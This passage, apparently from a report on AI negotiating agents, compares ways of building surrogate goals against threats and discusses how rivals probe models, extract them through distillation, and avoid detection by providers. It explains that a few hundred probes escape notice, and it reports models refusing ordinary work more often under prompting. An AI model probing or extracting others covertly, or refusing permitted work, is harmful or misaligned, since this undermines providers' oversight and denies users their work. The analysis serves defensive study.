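- The *three-step method* uses three separate conversations. In the first, the model checks whether someone is threatening to burn money. In the second, it rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it answers the rewritten threat.

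The model might take the threat less seriously if it knew that burning money is harmless. Separate conversations prevent this because the third one shows the model only an ordinary threat. If the first two steps work perfectly, the concession rates must match.

The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat, because a surrogate goal shouldn't change an agent's decisions in those cases. An agent that took the goal too literally might, for example, spend its principal's money campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes.

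| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in decisions when nobody makes a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5% |
| Prompt, without reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |

The percentages are rough conversions from squared differences. Prompting also changed how models responded to ordinary threats, which the other two methods hardly did. With prompting, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4 kept its scores on those tests but refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements. The three-step method had little or no effect on either kind of test.

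The three-step method seems the best choice because it matched nearly as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects, though it requires up to three model calls per message. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. It was also the only model the researchers fine-tuned, so the first row of the table may not hold for other models. The models are old, so a company would have to repeat the comparison on its own model.

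Small errors can defeat the purpose. Suppose the first step misses a fifth of the threats to burn money, and the agent ignores those. Its concession rate falls from 30% to 24%, and the rival's average gain from threatening to burn money falls from $1,600 to $880. He then does better by threatening the real campaign. If the agent instead gives in to threats to burn money more often than to ordinary ones, he gains more than he did from ordinary threats, which could attract new threateners.

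#### Why outsiders need to check

A rival who doesn't believe the agent cares about burnt money will threaten the campaign, so Oesterheld and colleagues stress that the surrogate goal must be credible. Probing can help by letting the rival compare the agent's responses to the two kinds of threat. Telling a 24% concession rate from a 30% one with reasonable reliability takes about 850 runs of each kind, which would cost about $24 at the prices assumed earlier.

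This works if the developer has built the goal into the public model. If the company added it through private instructions or its own three-step program, the rival would need access to a copy of the complete agent, and he might suspect the copy was fake. The company could ask an independent evaluator to confirm that the tested and deployed agents are the same.

MacAskill and Davidson imagine a similar solution between countries. In their example, a country threatens to attack a rival's data centres because it fears the rival's more advanced AI. In another version, both countries' AI systems follow a jointly negotiated and verified constitution, which reassures the weaker country because it knows what the rival's AI will and won't do.

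### Limiting access to a hosted model

If probing would reveal weaknesses, a provider may want to prevent it, most directly by limiting queries. At 1,000 queries a day, the map of 101 scenarios and ten threat sizes would take about three weeks. But a rival who already knows what he wants to threaten could test that threat 20 times with only 20 queries, so the limit would do little to stop him. It would also slow down honest evaluators, unless the provider gave verified ones a higher limit.

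Query limits make it harder to copy a model. RAND's short guide *Model Extraction* explains that an attacker can train a copy on answers collected from the original, then search the copy for vulnerabilities before targeting the original. A copy would let a rival run probes that the provider can't see. However, a copy that generally imitates the original well may give in to threats at a different rate.

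#### What providers have detected

The best public evidence on mass querying comes from attempts to copy models through *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to copy the reasoning ability of Google's Gemini models. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the models' internal reasoning.

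Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes much larger campaigns. Anthropic accuses three AI companies of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Anthropic found signs such as highly repetitive prompts, a narrow focus on particular abilities, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It has since tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the most common ways to set up fraudulent accounts. One network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, so the earlier checks were not enough.

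Replacing a model makes earlier findings about when it gives in to threats unreliable, but probers may be able to update them quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These reports show that providers can detect some very large campaigns. They include only what the companies found in their own investigations, so they don't show how many campaigns went unnoticed.

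#### Why a few hundred probes are harder to notice

A few hundred probes leave much less of a pattern than a large campaign does. Testing one cell 300 times takes 0.3% as many queries as the campaign Google described, and less than half the average of about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account in Anthropic's report. Anthropic notes that a single prompt of the kind it detected can look harmless, and that the pattern became clear when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

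A provider also can't reliably identify people who are planning threats from the content of their messages, because companies test their own agents, negotiators rehearse difficult conversations, and novelists write about blackmail. Suppose 100 of a provider's million users are planning threats, and a detector flags 90% of them but also 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 people who are planning threats and about 10,000 who aren't, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Blocking everyone it flagged would mostly stop legitimate work, including the testing that helps developers find weak cells.

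A provider could instead give worse answers to accounts it suspects. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions defences that can reduce the quality of a model trained on Gemini's answers. A similar defence against threat tests would also mislead honest evaluators, and it would give rivals less reason to believe the refusals they see.

#### Open-weight models

None of these limits applies to an open-weight model, because anyone can run a private copy. The developer can't replace those copies with a firmer version, so before release it has to find and fix the cases where the model gives in to threats. It also has to assume that rivals will eventually know exactly when the model gives in.

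A company that uses an open-weight model can still keep its instructions private, refer threats to a person, or fine-tune its own copy to be firmer. If it makes its copy firmer, it should tell people who might threaten it and give them some way to check. Otherwise, a rival who relies on results from probing the public version may threaten the company because he expects it to give in, and carry out the threat when it doesn't.
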